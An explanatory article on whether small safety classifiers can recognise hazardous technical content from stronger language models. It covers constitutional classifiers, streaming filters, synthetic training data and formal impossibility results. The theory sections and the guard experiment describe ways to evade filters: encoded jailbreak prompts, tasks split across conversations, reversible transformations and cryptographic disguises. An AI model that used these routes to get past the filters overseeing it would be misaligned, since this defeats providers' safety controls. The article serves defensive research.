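# Can small safety classifiers recognize hazardous technical content from stronger models?

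## What the filter has to decide, and why it is usually small

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that scores how likely a piece of text is to be harmful. Companies that offer large language models to the public run these classifiers alongside the model that answers the user (the served model), because a model's own training to refuse dangerous requests sometimes fails. Practitioners also call these classifiers guards or guardrail models, and most are much smaller than the served model whose output they screen.

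The difference in size becomes a worry when the text is hazardous technical content, meaning expert text or code that would materially help someone cause serious harm. Examples include a laboratory protocol relevant to biological weapons and a working exploit, which is a program that uses a software flaw to break into a system. The served model may know much more about virology or software flaws than the classifier can recognize. How much this difference, called the expertise gap, matters is not obvious in advance.

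### One exchange, from prompt to flag

Suppose a user types a question about microbiology into a chatbot. In the design that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built at Anthropic, the prompt first meets an input classifier, which reads all of it and can block it there. If the prompt passes, the served model starts to write its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an output classifier scores the answer again after every token. Write the full answer as tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$, and let $y = 1$ if the answer as a whole is harmful. After the first $T'$ tokens the output classifier estimates

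$$p(y = 1 \mid t_{1:T'}), \qquad T' \le T,$$

so it has to predict the character of the whole answer from the part that exists so far. If the estimate rises above a preset threshold, the system stops the stream. It has no way to take the stop back later, so one confident score anywhere is enough to end the answer. Sharma and colleagues therefore shifted the training, step by step, from the score at each token to the highest score reached up to that token.

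Small errors in the software around a good classifier can make it ineffective. During a trial in which Anthropic paid outsiders to break the system, a fault let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output classifier had flagged the answer. This made it seem that one participant had found a general way to bypass the system.

An output classifier without access to the prompt can miss hazardous answers, because an answer can look harmless on its own but mean something else when read with the question. For this reason, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which first checks the prompt and then checks the prompt and answer together as the answer is generated.

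Systems respond to a flag in different ways, the bluntest of which is a block. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, describes a refusal that can arrive before any output or partway through an answer, usually with a label for the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio". The developer should then discard any partial text, and can have the same request sent to another model, often a less capable one. The served model can also refuse on its own, but according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, those refusals reach the user as ordinary text.

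A flag can also trigger further review. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an openly released guard, suggests blocking high-confidence cyber-abuse automatically and sending less certain cases to a larger classifier or a human reviewer. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes delaying streamed output for some users while further checks run; if the check fails, no tokens appear. Flags also add to an account's record. OpenAI responds to repeated high-risk requests with an error and a warning email, and if they continue, usually past seven days, it ends the organization's access to the model. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers offline afterward to look for jailbreaks (prompts built to get around the safeguards) and attempts at them.

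### Cost, delay and streaming

Screening all traffic means paying to run the filter on every request, including the great majority that are harmless. As a rule of thumb, a language model with $N$ parameters performs about $2N$ operations per token. Cunningham and colleagues use this approximation to estimate that a classifier with 4 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion operations per token. By the same rule, a classifier as large as the served model would roughly double the computation for every token that both process, while one a tenth of the size would add about a tenth. The actual cost also depends on hardware, caching and how many tokens the classifier reads at once. Sharma and colleagues first guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers built from the same model. They later switched to the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, partly to save money, but the two Haiku classifiers still added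 23.7% to the cost of running the system.

Delay pushes in the same direction. Users of a chatbot or a coding assistant expect the first words almost at once, and a classifier that waited for the finished answer would take that away. Sharma and colleagues accordingly made streaming and a short time to the first token requirements of the design. Streaming in turn rules out some kinds of classifier. HaloGuard 1.0 reads a prompt and then writes out a verdict, which is tolerable once per prompt. Writing a verdict after every token of an answer would multiply the cost by the length of the verdict. Its successor, *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), has a backbone of only 0.8 billion parameters and writes nothing. It computes

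$$p_t = \operatorname{softmax}(W h_t + b)_{\text{unsafe}},$$

where $h_t$ is the backbone's internal state at token $t$, a list of 1,024 numbers, and $W$ is a 2-by-1,024 matrix that turns this state into one score for "safe" and one for "unsafe". The state at each token depends only on the text up to that point, so a single pass over the answer yields a verdict for every prefix of it.

Other open guards are somewhat larger. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) puts current ones at 1 to 9 billion parameters and notes that even these take seconds per request on an ordinary processor without a graphics card. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is much smaller, with versions of 86 million and 22 million parameters, according to the developer's model card as reported in *Exstill* (2026). These versions take about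 92 and 19 milliseconds, respectively, to check 512 tokens on a data-centre graphics card, but they look for jailbreaks and injected instructions, which is a narrower job than judging the substance of an answer.

Providers sometimes use larger classifiers. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal model that reasons through a written policy before it gives a verdict, and in some launches such reasoning took up to 16% of total compute. OpenAI says this kind of model suits domains too nuanced for smaller classifiers, among other situations. It is too slow to run on everything, so in biology a small, fast classifier first picks out the relevant content, an arrangement called a cascade.

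### Why the filter stays outside the customer's model

Many companies that host models let customers fine-tune them, which means training them further on the customer's own examples. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, including its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. *RefusalGuard* (2026) measured the effect with low-rank adaptation, a common method that takes little compute and trains a small add-on to the weights. After the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was deliberately tuned on harmful examples, attacks on it succeeded between 72% and 79% of the time, and a larger model with 14 billion parameters lost its refusals in the same way. There is less evidence here for accidental damage, but *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives an example of a response that turned from safe to unsafe after regular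 fine-tuning.

A host could try to protect the refusals themselves. *HyperSafe* (2026) sorts the available defences into methods that act during fine-tuning, methods that edit the weights afterwards, and separate safety models placed before or after the tuned one. The first kind requires control over the customer's training run. Editing the weights afterwards risks damaging the skill the customer was paying for. A separate classifier avoids both problems because the customer's training never touches its weights. The host can also put the same classifier in front of thousands of tuned models. Microsoft's hosting service has this layout, passing both the prompt and the completion through a set of classification models that run alongside the core model.

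The classifier is independent of the served model only in its weights. Fine-tuning the served model still changes the text the classifier has to read. A customer who tunes a model on specialist literature may well widen the expertise gap, since the classifier isn't trained on that literature. Some detectors that use little compute lack even this independence. Cunningham and colleagues use a linear probe, a very small classifier that takes the served model's internal activations as its input, and fine-tuning can shift those activations. A host that relied on a probe would need to check it again for each tuned model.

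### Same words, different text

These two harmless sentences about yeast share most of their vocabulary: "The brewery grows yeast in a warm broth and counts the living cells before each batch" and "Warm the broth to 30 degrees, add the yeast, stir it overnight and count the living cells in the morning." The first mentions that a procedure exists, and the second gives the steps. If the organism were dangerous, the first would still be general knowledge, but the second would be partway to a protocol. A classifier would have to separate them by their level of detail.

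In security, the difference between hazardous and harmless content often lies in purpose. One script might be described as "This script lists the open ports on our own servers and mails the result to the administrator", and another as "This script lists the open ports on the servers in the file and saves the result." (A port is a numbered point at which a computer accepts network connections.) The code behind the two descriptions could be identical, and a reader can't tell from the second whose servers are in the file. Anthropic, explaining the cyber classifiers on its Fable 5 model, states that "all security capabilities are dual use", meaning that they can help both attackers and defenders. SecurityBrief UK reported that the company sorts cyber activity into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use, with a different response to each.

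Some cases are easy to classify. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a plain-language account of the method, gives the example of recipes for mustard, which are allowed, and recipes for mustard gas, which are not. Cases are harder when the allowed and prohibited texts involve similar laboratory materials.

Recognizing hazardous technical text differs from the older task of spotting abuse or hate speech. Irony and quotation, among other things, can make abusive text hard to classify, but the harm lies in what the words express, and an ordinary fluent reader can usually see it. Hazardous technical text tends to be calm, correct and written like a textbook. Sharma and colleagues argue that a model gives a non-expert serious help only if its information is accurate, highly detailed and specific, and covers most of the steps on which the person needs guidance. Good technical writing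 has the same properties, and judging whether a passage has them takes some knowledge of the field.

General-purpose guards carry over much from the older task. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues put instructions for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons in the same category as instructions for violent acts, and cybercrime in the same category as fraud and drug offences. Weapons have no category of their own partly because there were too few public examples to support one. Developers of domain-specific classifiers get around this shortage by having a language model write the training texts.

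However, a classifier can be useful without verifying a protocol. It could flag any text that combines a sensitive subject with procedural detail, correct or not. That takes much less expertise, but it causes false alarms for researchers, whose legitimate work has the same two features. Anthropic has accepted some of these false alarms on its Fable 5 models. According to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers are intentionally broad and catch a large fraction of dual-use biology queries, and Anthropic does not currently recommend the models for professional biology research.

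### Measuring a classifier

How good a trade of this kind is depends on a few standard quantities. Let TP be the number of hazardous items that the classifier flags, FN the hazardous items it misses, FP the legitimate items it wrongly flags and TN the legitimate items it lets through. Then:

- Recall, or the true-positive rate, is TP / (TP + FN), the share of hazardous items that the classifier flags.
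- The false-positive rate is FP / (FP + TN), the share of legitimate items that it wrongly flags.
- Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that are in fact hazardous.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is high only when both are high.

All four depend on the threshold, the score above which a verdict counts as a flag. A lower threshold catches more hazardous items but also flags more legitimate ones, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. Sharma and colleagues chose theirs to maximize the true-positive rate on a set of jailbreaks, subject to limits on false positives. One limit allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of extra false positives on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot exchanges. Measuring false positives also requires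 harmless test items. The five public benchmarks that da Cruz Filho and colleagues used contain only unsafe prompts, so they had to add 600 harmless ones, many of them chosen because they superficially resemble violations.

Precision also depends on how rare hazardous items are. In an invented example, a provider handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are hazardous. Its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, or one false alarm in 2,000 legitimate exchanges.

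| | Hazardous | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 5,000 | about 5,095 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 9,994,900 | about 9,994,905 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Of the 5,095 exchanges flagged, 95 are hazardous, so precision is a little under 2%. The filter flags more than fifty legitimate exchanges for each hazardous one it catches. Perfect recall would barely raise precision, since 100 true flags among 5,100 is still about 2%. Cutting false alarms tenfold would raise it only to about 16%. For half of all flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to roughly one in 100,000. On a test set of 100 hazardous and 100 legitimate items, the same classifier at the same threshold would have an F1 of about 0.97, compared with about 0.04 on the day's traffic.

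A precision of 2% may be acceptable if a flag means that a second classifier checks the exchange or that another model answers, but it would be a poor basis for banning people. Both companies word their notices accordingly. Anthropic tells users that a block does not by itself indicate a policy violation, and OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says the same about OpenAI's notices. The five missed exchanges are harder to deal with because, in real traffic, nothing marks them as missed. A provider can count false alarms by reading what the classifier flagged, but to estimate recall it has to search millions of unflagged exchanges or rely on tests with known answers.

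## Whether recognizing dangerous content is easier than producing it: the theory

The hazardous exchanges that a small classifier misses depend partly on how much knowledge is needed to detect them. A classifier might recognize a protocol that it could not write, just as a librarian can shelve a chemistry textbook correctly without being able to follow it. There are good reasons to expect this, but it looks doubtful for some kinds of content. Several mathematical results also set limits on what any filter can do, although they mostly concern deliberately disguised text.

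### Topic, detail and correctness

A complete judgment of a technical answer would settle whether the topic is restricted, whether the text is specific enough to act on, and whether it is correct. A served model gives someone real help with a restricted topic only if its answer is both specific and correct. A filter has to judge the topic and the specificity but can often skip correctness. Suppose the yeast instructions quoted earlier called for broth at 80 degrees instead of 30, which would kill the yeast. A classifier that missed the error could still tell that the text was a procedure for growing a microorganism. If the organism were dangerous, blocking the faulty version would do little harm, since the procedure wouldn't have worked for anyone.

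Recognition is much easier when the classifier doesn't have to judge correctness, which is usually the hardest of the three to assess. Finding out whether a protocol works may take a specialist or an experiment, whereas the materials, quantities and order of steps can be read directly from the text.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) contains a more general argument that recognition is easier. To write a valid answer, a model in effect has to decide whether each candidate answer is valid, so generating valid answers is in some sense harder than recognizing them. But the argument doesn't address hazard, and it compares two tasks for a single model, so it doesn't show that a model with 4 billion parameters can judge what a much larger one writes.

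A small classifier can also acquire some of the larger model's knowledge through training. The stronger model generates and labels many hazardous and harmless texts, and the classifier learns to distinguish them, though its knowledge is limited to what these examples cover. It only has to give each text a single hazard score and doesn't need to be able to explain or continue the text.

Non-experts need text that names the materials and explains each step, and this detail may also make the text easier for a classifier to recognize. The argument is weaker for trained users, who may need only terse notes or a single missing value.

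### What a small classifier may not recognize

Even judging the topic takes some knowledge. Specialists refer to organisms by strain numbers and to chemicals by abbreviations, and a classifier trained on few examples of these names may mistake a restricted topic for a routine one. Its training examples may also lack a hazard entirely, either because researchers described it after the classifier was trained or because the developers left it out. The stronger model that generated the examples could have covered that hazard only if someone had thought to prompt it about it.

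It can be hard to judge how much a text's technical detail would help its reader. Quantities and numbered steps are easy to spot, but they don't show whether the text supplies information the reader lacked. One sentence that corrects a common mistake could help more than a page of textbook procedure, and a classifier would need knowledge of the field to recognize that. Some content, such as a protein sequence, isn't written in ordinary words. Each letter in the sequence stands for one amino acid, and knowing English doesn't help a classifier tell whether the protein is a toxin.

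Other hazards are spread over several texts, each harmless on its own. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Its individual functions can be benign, and a user could request them in separate conversations. A filter that checks one conversation at a time would never see the whole program, however large the filter was. However, the user has to know how the parts fit together. In the extreme case, a user could assemble a forbidden text from single letters, but would have to know the text already. Splitting a task therefore helps a knowledgeable attacker much more than a novice.

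### Formal limits on filtering

The broadest limit comes from Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether the program has a given kind of behaviour, unless every program has it or none does. Glukhov and colleagues apply this to filters meant to block malicious code. The theorem rules out a perfect filter even with unlimited time, so it applies equally to small and large classifiers. It also assumes computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't technically apply to real machines and texts of limited length, but they point to malware detection as evidence that the practical problem is hard anyway.

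Their second result does cover texts of limited length. Let $\Sigma^n$ be the set of all texts up to length $n$, and let $P$ be the texts that the filter should allow. The served model can apply any reversible transformation that the user asks for, such as encryption. The user can undo the transformation, but the filter sees only the output and doesn't know which transformation the model applied, if any. Finally, a text counts as forbidden whenever the user can recover a forbidden text from it. Under these assumptions

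$$P \in \{\emptyset, \Sigma^n\},$$

which means that the filter must block everything or allow everything. Any harmless-looking text could, under some transformation, stand for a forbidden one. More computing power would not help, because the filter is missing information.

These assumptions are demanding. *Position* (2024), the same group's revision of the paper, notes that existing models may not be able to carry out every transformation and that attackers usually don't know in advance which outputs the filter allows. The strict result also doesn't extend to filters that read the prompt together with the answer, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. Such filters are still vulnerable to attackers who split up tasks, and still subject to the limits from Rice's theorem.

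The main theorem in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) concerns input filters that run much faster than the model they protect. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, which the filter has to let through, there exist a model and a way of writing harmful prompts that the model acts on but no such filter can tell from the innocent ones. According to *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, if the model takes about $t$ steps, the theorem covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than $t^{\varepsilon}$, for some constant $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1.

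The weaker filter fails because recovering the harmful meaning takes a long computation, which the model can run and the filter can't. Without it, the prompt looks like any other. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that a sender can seal quickly but nobody else can open without a set amount of computing, even with many machines in parallel.

Ball and colleagues also prove versions of the result for filters whose running time can be any polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Such a filter can be more powerful than the model, but these versions require the user and the model to cooperate, either by sharing a secret key or through a public key that belongs to the model.

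Their theorem on output filters also applies to filters that run for longer than the model. For every model, there is a second model and a measure of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful by that measure, but no polynomial-time filter can distinguish them from the first model's outputs. The measure of harm represents a text's eventual effects in the world. Neither the model nor the filter has access to this measure, and computing it can require far more computation than either has available.

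| Result | Power of the filter | What the model and user can do | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glukhov and colleagues, programs | Any algorithm, unlimited time | The model can output any program | Computers with unlimited memory |
| Glukhov and colleagues, transformed outputs | Unlimited, but it sees only the output | The model applies any reversible transformation and the user undoes it | Anything the user can turn back into forbidden text is forbidden |
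| Ball and colleagues, prompts | Much faster than the model | A specially built model, with no shared secret | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Ball and colleagues, prompts with cooperation | Any polynomial time | The user has a secret key shared with the model, or the model's public key | One-way functions (easy to compute, hard to reverse) or public-key encryption |
| Ball and colleagues, outputs | Any polynomial time, even more than the model | A specially built model and measure of harm | Time-lock puzzles exist |

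### Lacking expertise and being deceived

A classifier can miss a hazardous text because it lacks the expertise to recognize the content or because the content is disguised. A tester can distinguish these causes by showing the classifier the same content in plain form. If the classifier flags the plain version, the disguise caused the miss. If it misses the plain version too, it probably lacks the expertise, although a threshold set too high would have the same effect. Better training examples or a larger classifier may supply the missing expertise. Neither is sure to help against a disguise, and the theorems describe disguises that a classifier could not undo however much virology it knew.

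A small experiment in the 2026 version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* comes close to this comparison. Ball and colleagues gave 1,097 jailbreak prompts to two openly released guards. Llama Guard 2, with 8 billion parameters, let 34% through, and ShieldGemma, with 2 billion, let 79% through. They then encoded the prompts in five simple ways. Llama Guard's figure rose to between 66% and 88%, while ShieldGemma's ranged from 78% to 92%. Llama Guard's increase is evidence that disguise matters. Cryptography isn't needed to explain the failures before encoding, and better training might remove many of them. Simple encodings are also much weaker than the disguises in the proofs, since a filter built to decode them could do so with little compute.

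In the same experiment, larger served models got a higher share of their answers past the output filter. With Llama Guard as the filter, the share rose from 59% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 67% for a 24-billion-parameter model. An expertise gap would produce this pattern, but the three served models came from different families, and the measure counted every answer that passed, harmful or not.

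The theorems matter very little for an ordinary hazardous answer, written in plain language because nobody tried to hide it. Ball and colleagues concede that if harm is easy to determine, output filters are "trivial to construct". They also conclude that an output filter fails when it is computationally weaker than the environment that uses the output, which includes the user. A novice following a plain protocol does no long computation to recover its meaning, so the filter doesn't have to either. The filter may still fail to recognize the protocol, but testing is needed to find out how often. Glukhov and colleagues similarly say their undecidability result shows that there are edge cases no filter can verify, but that attackers may not be able to find them reliably. A classifier that is wrong on some rare program can still be right on nearly all the code it checks. *No Perfect Guardrail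 & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a later paper on what filters can decide, therefore treats average error as a separate question, as it does outputs of limited length.

Marinov and Fitzgerald point out that the input-filter theorem also relies on a malicious model built to work with the disguised prompts, so it doesn't show that an honestly trained model already in use is open to the attack. This isn't an independent reply, since it comes from a lecture by Greg Gluch, one of the paper's authors. Ball and colleagues accept that the model may look contrived, but argue that attacks that first seemed artificial have often become real. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum, a blockchain platform, through a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case. Their argument is stronger for companies that host fine-tuned models. A customer who chooses the training data has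 some influence over how the model behaves, so cooperation between model and user is more plausible there than with a provider's own model.

The input-filter theorem rules out only filters that use far less computation than the model, so it does not support the conclusion by Ball and colleagues that resources for safety must match or exceed those for capability. In a hypothetical case, a model with 400 billion parameters writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, and a classifier with 4 billion parameters reads a prompt of 1,000 tokens. At $2N$ operations per token, where $N$ is the number of parameters, the model performs about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ operations and the classifier about $8 \times 10^{12}$, or 2,000 times fewer. The classifier's total is still roughly $t^{0.8}$, where $t$ is the model's total. Whether the theorem would cover this classifier depends on the constant $\varepsilon$, whose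 value the theorem leaves open, and on how many of the operations must run in sequence.

In this example, the model has 100 times as many parameters as the classifier, and the length of its reasoning multiplies the difference in compute by another 20. A provider that compares only parameter counts will underestimate the imbalance. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) makes the related point that filters have to decide quickly on a fairly shallow analysis, while the model can reason at length where the filters cannot inspect it.

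Ball and colleagues also argue that an equally powerful filter would make little sense, because a provider could then use the filter in place of the model. Anthropic, however, first guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers built from the same model. A host might also want a classifier as large as the specialized model a customer has trained, because the host's classifier cannot replace that model.

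Their other recommendation is to give safeguards access to the model's internals. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) supports this on practical grounds, arguing that external guards don't use the rich information in the model's internal states. Linear probes already do. They could help with plain text as well as disguised text, because a probe can use what the served model has learned about a field to narrow the expertise gap without a larger classifier. However, Glukhov and colleagues caution that internal states are at best a proxy for what a text contains, and that attackers may be able to exploit the difference.

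## How domain-specific classifiers are trained on synthetic data

Unlike a probe, which can draw on what the served model has already learned about a field, a separate classifier has to learn the field from examples. Most of these examples are synthetic, partly because a company that uses real conversations has to protect its customers' privacy. Sharma and colleagues describe at length how to make such examples in their paper on Constitutional Classifiers, but they withheld some details to keep the system secure.

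### From a rule to a labelled example

Developers begin with a constitution, a written list of permitted and restricted content categories. Sharma and colleagues published the constitution for a classifier that is meant to detect only chemical weapons information. Its harmful list covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering certain listed chemicals, and getting around the controls on them. The harmless list is much longer and includes about forty chemistry topics, from cooking to batteries. "Very basic or vague information about chemical weapons" is also on the harmless list, so the rules separate general knowledge from usable detail.

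One of the harmless categories is the chemistry of soap and detergent production. A helpful-only model, which answers without refusing, writes questions in this category, such as the invented example "Why does home-made soap need weeks to cure?" The model then writes an answer, perhaps that the bar loses water and hardens while the last of the lye reacts with the oils. The question and answer go into the training set with the label $y = 0$, for harmless. The label is based on what the developers asked the model to write, and the published recipe includes no step in which a chemist reads the individual texts.

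Sharma and colleagues had the model write both harmful and harmless outputs for each query. An output classifier trained on such pairs can't rely on the question's topic and has to classify the answer by what it reveals.

Next, another model removes accidental refusals, since even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses. If a refusal stayed in the set with a harmful label, the classifier would learn to flag refusals. Software then makes variants of the remaining texts by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the standing instructions around them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The soap question might be translated into Portuguese or rewritten as a terse note, but it keeps the label $y = 0$ because its meaning hasn't changed.

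As an exception, the input classifier's instructions require it to flag any dialogue that tries to teach the served model a cipher, whatever the content. Under this rule, even a question about soap counts as harmful if it comes with a cipher. This causes some false alarms, but the classifier doesn't have to decode anything.

The developers can also add automated attacks. They give a helpful-only model forbidden questions and descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques, and have it write new jailbreak attempts, some of them several turns long. Finally, they mix in ordinary harmless text. Sharma and colleagues collected theirs from outside contractors, not from conversations in Anthropic's products.

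Some entries in the harmless half have nothing to do with chemistry but echo the wording of the harmful half:

| Restricted category | Harmless category with similar wording |
|---|---|
| Finding out how to access chemical laboratories | Accessing a college laboratory |
| Purifying restricted chemicals | Purification of natural gas |
| Scaling up production of restricted chemicals | Scaling up production of agriculture |
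| Developing release systems for a weapon | Developing release systems for a computer program |

A classifier that only reacted to "purification" or "release system" would get these wrong. Other entries cover dangerous subjects outside the classifier's scope, such as making a bomb or writing ransomware, and count as harmless here. A host that ran only this classifier would rely on the served model's own refusals to block them.

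### Training a classifier that can stop an answer

Sharma and colleagues got the best results by starting from a base model, which has learned to predict text but hasn't been trained as an assistant. Classifiers built from the finished assistant did worse, probably because its harmlessness training conflicts with narrower rules. For instance, an assistant may have learned to treat all talk of explosives as harmful, while the chemical constitution restricts only content related to chemical weapons. Models trained only to be helpful were also worse starting points than base models.

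The input classifier reads the prompt inside a template that explains its task, then predicts the next words of a sentence stating whether the dialogue is harmful. The output classifier instead has an extra layer, called a value head, that turns the model's internal state at each token into a raw score $z$. A function $\sigma$ then converts this score into a probability between 0 and 1. In tests, classifiers with a value head were less accurate than ones that predicted words, but Sharma and colleagues accepted the lower accuracy because the value head made streaming simpler.

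For an answer with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$ and label $y$, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(y, t_{1:T}) = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big).$$

Each term of the sum is a binary cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a wrong probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}(y, p) = -y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p).$$

If the answer is harmful, the penalty is about 0.1 when the classifier puts the probability of harm at 0.9, and about 2.3 when it puts it at 0.1. The other term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$, penalizes the model for failing to predict the next token of the text, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. It acts as a regularizer, so the model has to keep its general language ability while it learns to classify.

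The sum over $T'$ allows the system to stop an answer midway. The loss compares the score after every token with the label of the whole answer, so the classifier learns to predict that label from the answer's opening. Training only on complete answers would not teach the classifier to score partial ones reliably. The system can also keep the computation for earlier tokens in memory, so scoring each new token takes little computation.

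The gradual shift from each token's own score to the highest score so far takes this form:

$$p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'}) = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_{T'}) + \omega \max_{\tau \le T'} \sigma(z_\tau).$$

The weight $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Using the maximum from the start could make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token would receive a learning signal.

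A filter that scores every token can still stop an answer too late. To measure this, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. When the output classifier had blocked an answer, they cut it at the point where its score crossed the threshold and had a language model judge the text the user would already have seen. The model judged that text harmful on its own in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts.

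Cunningham and colleagues describe a less obvious flaw in the loss. Suppose two answers both open with "Put on gloves and open a window", and then one explains how to clean an oven while the other describes making a restricted chemical. The opening is harmless in both, but the loss compares the classifier's predicted probability of harm, $p$, with $y = 0$ in the first answer and $y = 1$ in the second. The total penalty on the opening, $-\log p - \log(1-p)$, is smallest at $p = 0.5$, so the classifier learns to give the opening that score. This estimate is accurate for a training set where half of such openings lead to something harmful, but it is too high for real traffic, where hardly any do.

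Cunningham and colleagues changed the loss for their linear probes. They average the raw score over the last 16 tokens, giving $\bar z_t$, so that one odd token can't trigger a flag. Then they weight the penalty at each token by

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t / \tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'} / \tau)},$$

where $\tau$, here a constant set to 1, controls how sharply the weight concentrates on high scores. Take an answer with averaged scores of −3, −3 and 3 at three points. The low-scoring points receive about 0.25% of the weight each and the high-scoring one 99.5%. If the answer is harmful, the probe pays almost nothing for having rated its opening as safe. If the answer is harmless, the high score was a mistake and attracts nearly the full penalty. On jailbreaks written by people, probes trained with both changes let fewer attacks through than probes trained with either one alone.

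The last step is to set the input and output thresholds together. Besides the limit on multi-turn WildChat conversations, Sharma and colleagues allowed false positives of at most 5% on single-turn WildChat queries and a rise of at most 5% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

### What happens without the harmless categories

Harmless examples reduce false alarms, and Sharma and colleagues report in an appendix that these examples also help the classifier catch attacks. The team retrained its chemical classifiers without the texts generated from the harmless categories, but kept the fixed pool of ordinary text. Adding the generated texts back improved robustness to jailbreaks by over 40%.

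Harmless training examples can help a classifier catch dangerous content by letting developers lower the blocking threshold. A classifier trained on plenty of dangerous chemistry and almost no harmless chemistry might give a harmless answer about soap a score of 0.7 and a lightly disguised weapons protocol a score of 0.65. To avoid blocking the soap answer, the developers would have to set the threshold above 0.7, which would let the protocol through. If the training set also included soap, fermentation and batteries, the soap answer might score 0.1, and the developers could lower the threshold to 0.5 and catch the protocol. These numbers are invented, but they fit Sharma and colleagues' explanation that harmless examples help the model delineate the queries used for calibration.

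The team also removed the harmless categories one group at a time: ordinary chemistry, ordinary subjects outside chemistry, and dangerous subjects outside chemistry. Every removal made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier, and no single group mattered most for both. Everyday text evidently doesn't substitute for examples chosen to show where a boundary lies.

Developers can also expand the harmless list in response to mistakes. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues reduced false positives by finding topics that one version of the classifier wrongly blocked, adding them as harmless categories and retraining. An early CBRN prototype had refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. With the improved method and the same constitution, the refusal rate was about 1.74%. The harmless categories don't account for the whole drop, because the team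 also changed the thresholds and the training data, among other things.

### A model, a treaty or a specialist

Writing the training examples requires knowledge of chemistry, and in this pipeline most of that knowledge comes from the helpful-only model. The model can write any number of examples for every category, and developers can generate a new set when the rules change. However, the examples are limited by what the model knows, and a smaller host may not have a strong helpful-only model, since AI laboratories don't usually release them.

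Developers can use reference documents to settle some questions that a model might get wrong. The chemical constitution identifies dangerous substances by referring to Schedules 1 and 2 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, instead of leaving the decision to the generator. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few or no uses outside weapons, and Schedule 2 contains chemicals that have some legitimate uses but still pose a significant risk. The constitution restricts discussion of how to produce Schedule 1 chemicals, but for Schedule 2 it restricts only attempts to get around controls. A treaty list gives a classifier's developers a firm boundary that they can check, but it covers only the substances that governments have agreed to list, and it can't be used to determine whether a particular paragraph about one of them would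 help a novice.

Developers need people who know the field for that kind of judgment. Sharma and colleagues credit three contributors for domain expertise on areas of harm, so even the mostly automatic pipeline had some specialist help. Specialists are slower and more expensive than a model and can't write training sets of this size, so they are more useful for deciding what the categories should be and checking a sample of the results. Their help is harder to replace for nuclear weapons, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and a private company can't check its rules against it.

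### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic built its nuclear classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The cooperation began with testing. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA specialists had been trying since April 2024 to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment.

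According to Anthropic, after a year of such tests the NNSA gave the company a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let the agency share it. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams then used the list to build a real-time classifier.

The NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic had to protect user data, so neither could share its best test material with the other, and they used synthetic prompts instead. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of test cases, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the test cases through the classifier, and the NNSA checked whether the scores matched the expected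 labels. Anthropic then revised its approach based on the results and repeated the process.

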